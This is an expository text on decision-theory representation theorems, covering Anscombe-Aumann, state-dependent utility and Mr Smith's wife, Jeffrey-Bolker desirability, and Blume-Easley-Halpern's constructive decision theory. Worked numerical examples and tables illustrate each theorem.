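In this theorem an act assigns a lottery, rather than a single outcome, to each state. Anscombe and Aumann compared the uncertainty about the state to a horse race, where people disagree about the chances, and the lotteries to a fair roulette wheel, where anyone can work them out. One such act gives John an even chance of £100 if the sixth egg is good and £20 for certain if it is rotten.

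HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* defines the mixture αf + (1 − α)g of two acts f and g as the act that gives the lottery αf(s) + (1 − α)g(s) in each state s. If f pays £100 when the egg is good and nothing when it is rotten, and g does the reverse, then an equal mixture of f and g gives John an even chance of £100 whatever the condition of the egg.

The first three axioms are weak order, continuity and independence, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem but applied to acts. Anscombe and Aumann add two more:

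1. Monotonicity. If the agent ranks the lottery f(s) at least as high as g(s) for every state s, then f ≽ g. Here she compares the two lotteries as if she would get them in every state.
2. Non-triviality. f ≻ g for some acts f and g.

An agent satisfies all five axioms if and only if she ranks acts by Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery she gets in state s. The probability P is unique, and u is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Measuring P takes one comparison per event. If John is indifferent between getting £100 if the egg is good and a lottery that pays £100 with probability 0.7 whether or not the egg is good, his probability that the egg is good is 0.7.

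The proof begins by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to acts, which supplies a function V that ranks them and satisfies

V(αf + (1 − α)g) = αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g).

Set V to 0 for the act that pays nothing in either state. Now take any act f and split it in two. Let f₁ give f's lottery if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten, and let f₂ give nothing if the egg is good and f's lottery if it is rotten. An equal mixture of f₁ and f₂ gives John, in each state, a half chance of f's lottery and a half chance of nothing. An equal mixture of f and the act that pays nothing gives him exactly the same. The two mixtures are one and the same act, so V(f) = V(f₁) + V(f₂). The same argument works for any finite number of states, and the result is

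V(f) = Σ V_s(f(s)),

where V_s(L) is the value of getting lottery L in state s and nothing in the others. Within each state, V_s(L) is the average of a number v_s(x) for each outcome x, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.

Monotonicity turns this sum into an expected utility. It implies that John ranks lotteries the same way in every state, except in null states, where he is indifferent between them all. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, functions that rank lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. Getting nothing has the value 0 in every state, so v_s(x) must equal a_s · u(x), where the number a_s is zero for null states and positive for the rest. Anscombe and Aumann divide each a_s by their total, so that the results add up to 1, and take these as John's probabilities. Suppose £100 is worth 70 to him if the egg is good and 30 if it is rotten,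 while £25 is worth 35 and 15. Both prizes give the ratio 7 to 3, so his probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

Without monotonicity, the proof gets only as far as the sum of the V_s. If £25 were worth 35 with a good egg and only 10 with a rotten one, the odds calculated from £100 would be 7 to 3, but those calculated from £25 would be 7 to 2. The numbers v_s(x) would still predict every choice John makes among acts. But each is a probability multiplied by a utility, and his choices don't determine the two factors separately, so a value of 70 could be 0.7 times 100 or 0.35 times 200.

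### The rescaling argument

Monotonicity guarantees that every prize gives the same ratio, but the ratio may still have nothing to do with belief. If a rotten egg reduced John's enjoyment of every prize by the same proportion, his values would also be 70 and 30 for £100, and 35 and 15 for £25.

This holds for any representation with a finite number of states. Choose a positive factor a(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide every utility in that state by it. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their total K = Σ P(s) · a(s). In symbols,

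P′(s) = P(s) · a(s) / K and u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s).

The factor a(s) cancels when we multiply probability by utility. Every act's new expected utility is its old one divided by K, so the order of the acts stays the same.

Suppose the walker gives rain a probability of 0.5, and her utility for a sum of money is the number of pounds, whatever the weather. Let the factor be 1/3 for rain and 1 for dry weather. The probability of rain becomes 1/6 and that of dry weather stays at 1/2, for a total of 2/3. Dividing by this total gives 0.25 and 0.75. The utility of money in the rain triples.

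| Act | EU with P(rain) = 0.5 | EU with P(rain) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.5 · 10 = 5 | 0.25 · 30 = 7.5 |
| £10 if it is dry | 0.5 · 10 = 5 | 0.75 · 10 = 7.5 |
| £4 in any weather | 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 4 = 4 | 0.25 · 12 + 0.75 · 4 = 6 |

Every figure in the last column is 1.5 times the one beside it. If an observer sees the walker treat the two £10 bets as equal, he can't tell from this alone whether she thinks rain is as likely as not, or thinks it unlikely but badly wants money for a taxi if it comes.

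The factors can be any positive numbers, so this method can produce any probabilities that are positive for every non-null state. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that even an agent who satisfies all of Savage's postulates reveals nothing about her beliefs except that she gives every non-null event a positive probability. The uniqueness halves of Savage's theorem and of Anscombe and Aumann's are mathematically correct, but they assume that the agent's utilities are constant across states, which her preferences don't show.

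### Mr Smith's wife

Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. The problem concerns a man, usually called Mr Smith, whose gravely ill wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer wants to learn from Mr Smith's bets how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. Baccelli supposes that Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife asks for his opinion before agreeing to the operation, to show why anyone would want to know his belief rather than predict his behaviour.

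Baccelli considers four ways her death might change the utility he gets from money. In each, £x has a utility of x if she lives.

| Mr Smith as a widower | Utility of £x if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | different beliefs for different prizes |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
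| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband can choose between two bets. One pays if his wife lives and a spinner with five equal sectors stops on the only red one, which has a joint probability of 0.1. The other pays if she dies, which has a probability of 0.5. With a prize of £100, their expected utilities are 0.1 · 100 = 10 and 0.5 · √100 = 5, so he chooses the first bet. With a prize of £9, they are 0.9 and 1.5, so he chooses the second. Changing his choice with the size of the prize violates P4, so the observer can at least see that something is wrong.

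The ascetic husband would rather have nothing than money if his wife dies. A bet that pays £1 on her death has an expected utility of −1/3, and one that pays £1 on an impossible event has an expected utility of 0, so he prefers the second. He satisfies P4 but violates P3. Baccelli says that he violates no other postulate, but P3 was later proved redundant, so he must violate another. He also violates P7, because he ranks £1 for certain at least as high as either outcome of "£1 if she lives, nothing if she dies", yet prefers that bet, which has an expected utility of 2/3, to the certain £1, which has 1/3.

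The devastated and downhearted husbands are more troubling because they satisfy every postulate. If money means nothing to Mr Smith once his wife is dead, her death is a null event and Savage's theorem gives it a probability of zero. If he believes the probability of her death is 1/2 but would enjoy money half as much after it, he values a pound at 0.5 · 1 in the state where she lives and 0.5 · 0.5 in the state where she dies. The ratio is 2 to 1, so a theorem that assumes constant utility gives her death a probability of 1/3. His wife would get a falsely encouraging answer, and his bets would not reveal the error.

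Taken literally, a utility function for money that is the same in both states also implies that Mr Smith doesn't care whether his wife lives, as long as his bank balance is the same. Bets can't correct this either, because adding a million to all his utilities in the state where she lives raises the expected utility of every act by the same amount, so his choices don't change.

### Dollars and yen

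Choosing the representation with constant utility because it is the simplest does not always settle what an agent believes, since two representations can both have constant utility but assign different probabilities. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example in 1990. In a version of it with two states, tomorrow's exchange rate will be either 100 or 150 yen to the dollar. An agent is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 at the lower rate and a bet that pays $1 at the higher one. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, she thinks the two rates equally likely.

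Now suppose the observer pays her in yen. She can change money as soon as she receives it, so $1 is worth 100 yen to her in one state and 150 yen in the other. She is therefore indifferent between 100 yen at the lower rate and 150 yen at the higher one. If it is the yen that has the same utility in both states, and small sums have utility in proportion to their size, then

100 · P(lower rate) = 150 · P(higher rate),

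and her probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. She has not changed her mind about anything. Her bets in each currency satisfy the axioms, and in each case the theorem delivers a unique probability. If the observer offers prizes in both currencies at once, monotonicity fails, because she prefers 125 yen to a dollar at the lower rate and a dollar to 125 yen at the higher one. So the fact that an agent's bets satisfy the axiom for one kind of prize is weak evidence that the prize really has a constant value for her. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, later examined how the currency in which people settle their losses affects the ranking of decisions more generally.

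### Savage's reply

Savage answered Aumann by describing the outcomes more fully, as he had done for the problem of the bathing suit and the tennis racket. Mr Smith wins "£50 and my wife has recovered" or "£50 and my wife has died", rather than just £50. There is no reason to think that the utility of either outcome varies with the state once the description includes everything he cares about.

Baccelli objects first that the theorem now requires Mr Smith to rank contradictory acts, such as one that gives him "£50 and my wife has recovered" even if the operation kills her. The second objection is that the redescription rules out in advance state-dependent utility, which insurance economists routinely use without difficulty, for example when they assume that money is worth less to people in poor health. This objection seems weaker to the extent that the fuller outcomes can record the same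 facts, since an extra £50 can still add less utility to "my wife has died" than to "my wife has recovered". The impossible acts, however, raise all the same difficulties as constant acts.

Some decision theorists give up on separating beliefs from utilities and work only with the products v_s(x). The products require neither P3 nor P4, and they are enough to predict much of what economists want to predict. Those predictions don't depend on whether the walker thinks rain is likely or wants a taxi, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether it will rain and whose only source of information is the walker.

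### Observing more than choices among acts

Drèze proposed observing people who can influence the events they bet on, such as an archer. If the archer can win £100 by missing the target, he may miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. But where he aims shows whether he prefers to hit or miss at given payoffs. Suppose he doesn't care whether he hits when a hit pays £20 and a miss pays £50, and also doesn't care when a hit pays £40 and a miss pays £90. Then an extra £20 after a hit is worth as much to him as an extra £40 after a miss. This compares his utilities across the two states, which bets alone cannot do, and it fixes the factor that the rescaling argument left free.

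Drèze therefore rejected an assumption that Anscombe and Aumann had needed, that an agent doesn't mind whether the roulette wheel spins before or after the horse race. An archer who learns his prizes before he shoots can aim for the best one. But as Baccelli points out, Mr Smith can't affect the operation, and an economist who forecasts a recession usually can't affect the recession, so Drèze's method doesn't help reveal their beliefs.

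Edi Karni and David Schmeidler suggested asking for preferences of another kind, among lotteries that settle the state as well as the prize. Mr Smith has to imagine that a coin toss will decide both whether his wife lives and how much money he gets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | she lives, £50 | she dies, £0 |
| Lottery 2 | she lives, £0 | she dies, £100 |

The lotteries' probabilities are stated, so his own opinion of the operation doesn't affect his answer. The downhearted husband is indifferent between these lotteries. As in Ramsey's coin bets, his indifference shows that two steps in utility are equal: £50 is worth as much to him if she lives as £100 is if she dies. The observer already knows from his ordinary bets that a pound counts for twice as much if she lives as if she dies. Utility accounts for all of that difference, so he must think the two outcomes equally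 likely.

The method requires a husband's imaginary and ordinary preferences to agree within each non-null state. When they agree, it recovers the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It cannot find the devastated husband's probability, but it shows that he is indifferent to money after his wife's death rather than certain that she will live.

Nobody could observe these preferences in Mr Smith's choices. He may well prefer "she lives, £100" to "she dies, £0", but he could never face a choice between them, because he would have to be certain both that she lives and that she dies. Baccelli therefore argues that choices alone can't identify the beliefs of someone who has no influence on the events in question. He thinks economists should accept some evidence of other kinds, since many of their results rely on assumptions about what people believe. The argument is persuasive,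 but if an observer can trust Mr Smith's answers about a coin that decides whether his wife lives, it isn't obvious why the observer shouldn't ask him directly how likely she is to survive. Baccelli answers that the hypothetical method still derives part of the belief from real bets, and so from something Mr Smith is prepared to act on.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: preferences among propositions

Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by dropping the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized in the 1960s, the agent ranks propositions by how much she would like them to be true. She places "It rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I take the umbrella and it rains" in a single ranking, and she has a probability for each.

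The theory calls the utility of a proposition its desirability. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that they can't both be true, then

des(A or B) = (P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

This is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is if one of them is true. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) applies it to Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends, which might bring on cramp. Suppose someone gives "I swim and get cramp" a probability of 0.02 and a desirability of −10, and "I swim and don't get cramp" a probability of 0.18 and a desirability of 10. The desirability of the swim is then (0.02 · −10 + 0.18 · 10) / 0.2 = 8.

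Savage had treated the swim as an outcome whose utility did not depend on any belief. Broome objects that its value depends on the probability of cramp, the value of getting cramp depends on the probability of drowning, and so on. Bolker's axioms require that every proposition can be divided further in this way, so the Jeffrey–Bolker theory has no final outcomes. The agent also never has to imagine a coin that determines the weather, which Jeffrey thought was the main advantage of his theory. A Savage act can attach any outcome to any state, whereas combining two propositions with "or" doesn't change how probable she thinks each is relative to the other.

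Preferences of this kind are closer to a person's feelings about news than to her choices. In another of Broome's examples, twins who think alike must each act nicely or nastily. If both act nicely they get 5 each, and if both act nastily they get 1 each. If they differ, the nasty twin gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. A twin who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her sister will act as she does should find "I act nicely" more desirable, at 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, than "I act nastily", at 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7 = 1.6. Yet she gets more by acting nastily whatever her sister does, and many decision theorists think a self-interested twin should do so. Broome thinks the theory works well as an account of what would be good news, even if it fails as an account of what to do. But if Broome is right, an observer who sees the twin act nastily can't infer that she ranks that proposition higher, and choices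 are even weaker evidence of the preferences from which Bolker's theorem starts.

### Averaging and impartiality

The theorem assumes that the agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all propositions except impossible ones. The result depends mainly on two further axioms.

Under the averaging axiom, if A and B are incompatible, then A ≻ B implies A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and A ~ B implies A ~ (A or B) ~ B.

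Suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, with A ~ B but not A ~ C. Impartiality requires that if (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D incompatible with both A and B.

Under Averaging, "A or B" ranks between A and B, because an agent who learns it is still unsure which of the two is true. Averaging also implies that no proposition in the ranking has probability zero, because if B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A.

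Impartiality provides a test of equal probability. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 0, and C has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 10. If A has a probability of 0.3, the desirability of "A or C" is 2/0.5 = 4. If B also has a probability of 0.3, the desirability of "B or C" is also 4, but if B has a probability of only 0.2, it is 2/0.4 = 5. So the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" exactly when she thinks A and B equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition the observer uses, much as P4 requires a test using bets to give the same result whatever the prize. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that explaining the axiom requires the formula it is supposed to support, but he thinks P4 has the same weakness.

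Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains what each axiom contributes to the proof. Let value(A) stand for P(A) · des(A), and consider the function

J(x, A) = x · P(A) − value(A).

For any fixed x, the function's value for a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of its values for each of them. For any fixed A, the function rises with x and reaches zero when x is the desirability of A. Bolker proved that averaging and continuity guarantee that some function has these two properties, so the agent's ranking yields a desirability for every proposition. But that function may have a more complicated form that contains no probability. Impartiality ensures that some function with these properties has the simple form above, which gives both a probability and a desirability.

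### A weaker uniqueness result

Even then, several probabilities usually fit the ranking. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't", to 0. A second probability and desirability represent the same preferences if and only if, for some positive number a and some number c,

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · des(A)) and des′(A) = a · des(A) / (1 + c · des(A)),

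where 1 + c · des(A) is above zero for every proposition A. Decision theorists call this change in desirability a fractional linear transformation. With c = 0 it only changes the unit. With any other c it also makes good news more probable and bad news less probable, or the reverse.

Suppose A has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, so not-A has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1. Suppose also that every proposition has a desirability strictly between −2 and 2. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the probability of A becomes 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75 and its desirability becomes 1/1.5 = 2/3. The probability of not-A becomes 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and its desirability becomes −1/0.5 = −2. The agent still prefers A to not-A, and a proposition that is certain to be true still has a desirability of 0.75 · 2/3 + 0.25 · (−2) = 0.

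Two propositions are too few to make this surprising, so divide A into A₁ and A₂, and not-A into B₁ and B₂.

| Proposition | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4375 | 0.857 |
| A₂ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| B₁ | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| B₂ | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.0625 | −6 |
| A₂ or B₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.667 |

Both columns of desirabilities give the same order, and in each the agent is indifferent between B₁ and "A₂ or B₂". But all four parts are equally likely under P, while under P′ the best part is seven times as likely as the worst. Her preferences therefore don't even determine which of two propositions she thinks more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from a 1964 result by C. Villegas: in a setting like Bolker's, where every proposition can be divided, two probability functions that put all propositions in the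 same order must be identical.

Jeffrey and Bolker attributed the weaker result to having less evidence, since they don't ask for preferences among gambles that could never happen. But in one respect their theory leaves less freedom than Savage's does when utility can vary with the state. The rescaling argument allows a separate factor for each state, while in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory a single number, c, determines all the changes in probability. This is because the agent ranks "it rains" against "it is dry" directly, which provides comparisons across states that bets don't contain. The formula also leaves the probability of a proposition unchanged if it is neither good news nor bad, such as the result of a coin toss with no stakes, because its desirability is 0. Such propositions resemble the ethically neutral ones on which Ramsey built his method.

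### When the probability is unique again

The possible values of c depend on how widely desirabilities vary. In the example, desirabilities lie between −2 and 2, so c can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and the probability of A can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If other propositions had desirabilities ranging from −20 to 20, c would have to lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and the probability of A between 0.475 and 0.525. If desirabilities have no upper or lower bound, c must be 0, so probabilities are unique and desirabilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation.

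Savage's postulates exclude unbounded utility, but Jeffrey and Bolker's theory can allow it. The St Petersburg lottery requires attaching chosen probabilities to ever larger prizes, and their theory contains no such constructed gambles. It is much harder to describe an agent with unbounded desirabilities. She has no best or worst proposition, but Broome notes that many agents with bounded desirabilities have none either, and he finds Jeffrey's exact condition too obscure to interpret. If an agent's desirabilities are bounded in only one direction, her probabilities are still not unique, because a suitable transformation makes the desirability function bounded. An observer could therefore see many of an agent's preferences without knowing whether her probabilities were unique.

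*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions the alternative of adding the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. The observer has to ask her for these judgements, but very few may be needed. If she judges A and not-A equally likely in the example above, then 0.5 · (1 + c) must be 0.5, so c is 0 and every other probability follows from her preferences. If she judges only that A is more likely than not-A, c must be positive, and a range of probabilities still fits.

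## Theorems that also construct the states: Blume, Easley and Halpern, and Bjorndahl and Halpern

Savage's theorem and Anscombe and Aumann's both start from a given list of states and outcomes. Real choices rarely come with such a list. Buying 100 shares of IBM or raising the minimum wage, for example, is not a function from states to outcomes until someone decides what the states and outcomes are. Savage wanted a state to describe every relevant aspect of the world, but an investor may not know which aspects are relevant to the price of a share.

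A bad list of states can lead to a bad decision. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) repeats a warning by Dominitz and Manski that listing too few states makes some undominated options look dominated, while listing too many can hide the fact that an option is dominated. If John's list omits the possibility that the sixth egg is rotten, breaking it into a saucer looks pointless, because he would get the same omelette and have to wash the saucer.

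The observer's list of states may also differ from the agent's. If an experimenter describes a choice in words and finds that people violate Savage's postulates, they may not be maximising expected utility, or they may be doing so with different states in mind from the experimenter's.

### Programs as options

In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2018), Blume, Easley and Halpern have the agent rank descriptions of what to do, and their theorem then constructs the states and outcomes. The descriptions are programs in a very simple language. The language has finitely many primitive tests, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the economy will be strong next year, and finitely many primitive choices, such as buying shares. Tests can be combined using "and" and "not". A program is either a primitive choice or has the form "if t then a else b", where t is a test and a and b are programs.

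An atom is a complete set of answers to the primitive tests, so n tests give 2ⁿ atoms. Suppose the two tests are whether the economy will be strong and whether the investor's broker recommends bonds. One program is "if the economy is strong, buy shares; else, if the broker recommends bonds, buy bonds; else keep the cash". It assigns buying shares to both atoms in which the economy is strong, and buying bonds and keeping the cash to one atom each. A program resembles one of Savage's acts, with atoms as states, except that it assigns primitive choices to them instead of outcomes. A primitive choice is not an outcome because what the investor ends up with after buying shares depends on things that aren't in the program.

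### The cancellation axiom

The main axiom compares lists of programs using multisets, collections in which order doesn't matter but repetition does. For example, {a, a, b} differs from {a, b, b}.

Suppose two lists of programs, A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ, assign the same multiset of primitive choices to every atom. Cancellation requires that if Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i below n, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ.

If two lists of n programs yield the same collection of choices in every circumstance, the axiom restricts how the agent can rank them position by position. When the agent finds the first list's program at least as good as the second's in each of the first n − 1 comparisons, it must find the second list's program at least as good in the last. Transitivity follows from the lists A, B, C and B, C, A, which contain the same programs. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, the axiom requires A ≽ C.

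Savage's sure-thing principle also follows. Consider four programs:

| Program | If t is true | If t is false |
|---|---|---|
| if t then a else c | a | c |
| if t then b else d | b | d |
| if t then b else c | b | c |
| if t then a else d | a | d |

The programs "if t then a else c" and "if t then b else d" yield a and b between them when t is true, and c and d when it is false. So do "if t then b else c" and "if t then a else d". If the agent ranks "if t then a else c" at least as high as "if t then b else c", cancellation therefore requires her to rank "if t then a else d" at least as high as "if t then b else d". So her preference between a and b given t doesn't depend on what she gets when t is false.

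Cancellation is stronger than transitivity and the sure-thing principle together. Blume and colleagues show this with a ranking of nine programs, which we can adapt to an investor with one test and a choice of shares, bonds or cash. Write S/B for "shares if the test comes out true, bonds otherwise". From best to worst, her ranking is

S/S, S/B, B/S, B/B, C/S, S/C, B/C, C/B, C/C.

She satisfies both weaker conditions. But she prefers S/B to B/S, so moving from bonds to shares is worth more to her when the test is true than when it is false. She also prefers B/C to C/B, so the same holds for moving from cash to bonds. Moving from cash to shares should then also be worth more to her when the test is true, yet she prefers C/S to S/C. Cancellation rules out these preferences because S/B, B/C and C/S together yield the same choices in each case as B/S, C/B and S/C.

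The cancellation axiom also excludes Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's ranking of events, which agrees with no probability function. Unlike Savage's P6, it does so without requiring infinitely many states. But cancellation is much harder to judge as a requirement of rationality, because it covers lists of any length.

### States and outcomes from the theorem

Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with complete preferences over a set of programs satisfies cancellation if and only if her preferences have a representation with finitely many states and outcomes. The representation includes a probability, a utility function, and a way of reading each test as an event and each program as a function from states to outcomes. The set of programs can be limited to the options she actually has, whereas Savage's theorem requires her to rank options she will never face.

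The first stage of the proof produces a number v for each pair of an atom and a primitive choice, such that the agent ranks programs by the sum of these numbers over the atoms. As in Anscombe and Aumann's proof, each number combines a probability and a utility. The second stage separates the two by defining each outcome as a pair of a primitive choice and an atom. For example, the outcome of buying shares in a strong economy is "shares, strong economy". The proof can then use any probability distribution that gives every atom a positive probability. The utility of each pair is its v divided by the probability of its atom.

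Suppose an investor has one test, whether the economy will be strong, and the values in the second column below.

| Outcome | v | Utility if P(strong) = 0.5 | Utility if P(strong) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shares, strong economy | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| bonds, strong economy | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| shares, weak economy | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| bonds, weak economy | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |

Buying shares has an expected utility of 0.5 · 12 + 0.5 · 2 = 7 with the first probability and 0.2 · 30 + 0.8 · 1.25 = 7 with the second. The expected utility of every other program also stays the same.

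This is the rescaling argument again. Requiring each outcome to have the same utility in every state no longer blocks it, because "shares, strong economy" can occur in only one state. The probability in the representation therefore gives no information about what the investor believes. Blume and colleagues accept this and conclude that separating beliefs from desires makes sense for these problems only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

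Even with suitable outcomes, a ranking of only a few programs determines little about an investor's probabilities. Suppose another investor ranks buying shares first, then "if strong then shares else bonds", then "if strong then bonds else shares", and buying bonds last. If shares and bonds each count as a single outcome with a constant utility, any probability of a strong economy above 1/2 fits this ranking. These are the only four distinct programs, so no further comparison can narrow the range.

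If the agent also ranks lotteries between programs, a continuity axiom and a version of cancellation that adds up probabilities instead of counting choices make the expected utility of every program unique up to a positive linear transformation. These axioms still don't determine the probabilities. In a third theorem, the observer specifies the outcomes, which might be sums of money, and assumes that the agent ranks them and lotteries over them the same way whatever the tests show. If her preferences were complete, he could then measure her probability for a test as Anscombe and Aumann did, but only if he also assumed, as they did, that money is worth as much to her in every state.

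### Agents who haven't made up their minds

Blume and colleagues don't require complete preferences. They point out that a person may fail to compare two options because she lacks time or finds the descriptions obscure, and that it would be strange for a theory of her tastes to ignore this. Without completeness, the theorem needs a stronger form of cancellation, in which the last pair of programs may appear several times. The representation is a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability and a utility function. The agent ranks A at least as high as B only if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every pair, and she has no preference if the pairs disagree.

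We can always use a single utility function and put all the disagreement into the probabilities, or use a single probability and put it all into the utilities. The first option requires more states. Suppose an investor can't compare IBM with Google and her language contains no tests, so there is only one atom. With one state and one utility function, each purchase would have a definite utility, and those utilities would rank the two. So the construction adds states that differ in how she would complete her ranking. IBM gives the better outcome in one state and Google does in another, and for each of these states her set of probabilities includes one that assigns it probability 1.

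A state is then a pair of an atom and a completed ranking. One advantage is that conditioning, the usual rule for learning from evidence, covers two kinds of learning. If the investor discovers that the economy is strong, she discards the atoms in which it is weak. If she decides that she prefers IBM, she discards the completions in which she doesn't. But it is hard to call these probabilities beliefs about the world, since her uncertainty is about her own preference.

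### The same facts in two descriptions

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some groups read how many people live after each treatment, and others read how many die. Blume and colleagues give the figures:

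| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| Dead by the end of the treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead within one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead within five years | 66 | 78 |

The last three rows follow from the first three by subtraction. Yet 18 per cent of people chose radiation when they read about survival, and 44 per cent did when they read about deaths. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in 100 would have chosen differently had they read the other description. Patients, students and physicians all found surgery substantially more attractive in the survival version.

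In a framework that starts from states, both descriptions pick out the same event, so a person who switches treatments when the description changes has inconsistent preferences. In the language of programs, "68 are alive after one year" and "32 are dead within one year" are separate tests, and an agent need not connect them. Let t₁ be the full survival description and t₂ the full mortality description. Someone who reads about survival compares "if t₁ then surgery else a" with "if t₁ then radiation else a". The comparison doesn't depend on a, by the sure-thing principle. Someone who reads about deaths makes the same comparison with t₂ in place of t₁.

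A patient might choose surgery after the first description and radiation after the second. For each state, the last column below gives the v of surgery minus the v of radiation, using one set of values that fits these choices.

| Survival description | Mortality description | Advantage of surgery |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 |
| true | false | 2 |
| false | true | −2 |
| false | false | 0 |

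Surgery is ahead by 1 + 2 = 3 under the survival description and behind by 1 under the mortality description, since 1 − 2 = −1. Her preferences satisfy cancellation, and she counts as an expected utility maximiser. A more sophisticated patient would be certain that 68 people are alive exactly when 32 are dead. Blume and colleagues call the collection of such certainties the agent's theory. If her theory includes this equivalence, the two middle states disappear and the first state alone determines both comparisons, so she has to choose the same treatment under both descriptions.

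The same approach can handle people who miss a purely logical connection. For example, "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is equivalent to "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))", but few people would notice. Blume and colleagues allow states in which one of two equivalent tests is true and the other false, and even states in which a test and its negation are both true. Their theorems still hold as long as only finitely many tests appear in the options.

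This represents framing effects neatly but explains them less convincingly. The patient in the table acts as if 68 people in 100 might be alive while some number other than 32 are dead. It seems more likely that the word "die" makes surgery frightening, and the representation can't distinguish these possibilities. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring a framing bias by the probability of the states in which one description is true and the other false. But if outcomes are pairs, any positive probabilities fit the patient's preferences, so the measure could be almost any number unless the observer has an independent reason for his choice of outcomes.

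### The closest state

A primitive choice such as "buy shares" has no internal structure in this theory. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes choices in the same language as tests. The option do(φ) makes the statement φ true, so raising the minimum wage to $15 is do(the minimum wage is $15), and do(true) is doing nothing. The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, though the theorem contains no causal equations.

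These options leave a lot open, such as whether businesses close or people lose their jobs if the minimum wage is $15. To evaluate an option, an agent has to fill in the rest, and the theorem represents her as doing this with a selection function. For each state and each statement φ, the function picks one state in which φ is true, which we can think of as the closest such state to the original one. Robert Stalnaker introduced such functions in 1968 to interpret sentences of the form "if this were so, that would be so".

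The selection function, the states, the probability and the utility function all come from the agent's preferences. She counts as indifferent between two options given an atom W if she is indifferent between "do the first if W holds, otherwise do nothing" and "do the second if W holds, otherwise do nothing". An atom X counts as at least as close to W as Y if, given W, she is indifferent between do(X or Y) and do(X).

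Suppose a minister cares about two things, whether the minimum wage is $15 and whether people lose their jobs. At present the wage is lower and jobs are safe. Let X be "a $15 wage and job losses" and Y be "a $15 wage and no job losses". Then do(X or Y) amounts to raising the wage. If she is indifferent between raising the wage and deliberately bringing about X, but would prefer to bring about Y, then she treats X as closer to the present situation than Y, meaning she thinks raising the wage would involve job losses.

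Bjorndahl and Halpern assume that her preferences are complete and satisfy four axioms:

1. Cancellation, with options of the form do(φ) as the primitive choices.
2. Centering. If ψ entails φ, she is indifferent between "if ψ then do(φ), else do nothing" and doing nothing. Making something true when it is already true changes nothing.
3. Sufficiently specific conditions. Suppose φ is equivalent to "φ₁ or … or φₙ". Then for every atom W there is some φᵢ such that, given W, she is indifferent between do(φᵢ) and do(ψ) for every ψ that φᵢ entails and that itself entails φ. In particular, she is indifferent between do(φᵢ) and do(φ).
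4. Transitivity of closeness. If X is at least as close to W as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as close as Z.

The third axiom makes any two atoms comparable in closeness, the fourth puts them all in order, and centering lets W come first in its own order. Doing φ in W then amounts to bringing about the first atom in W's order where φ is true.

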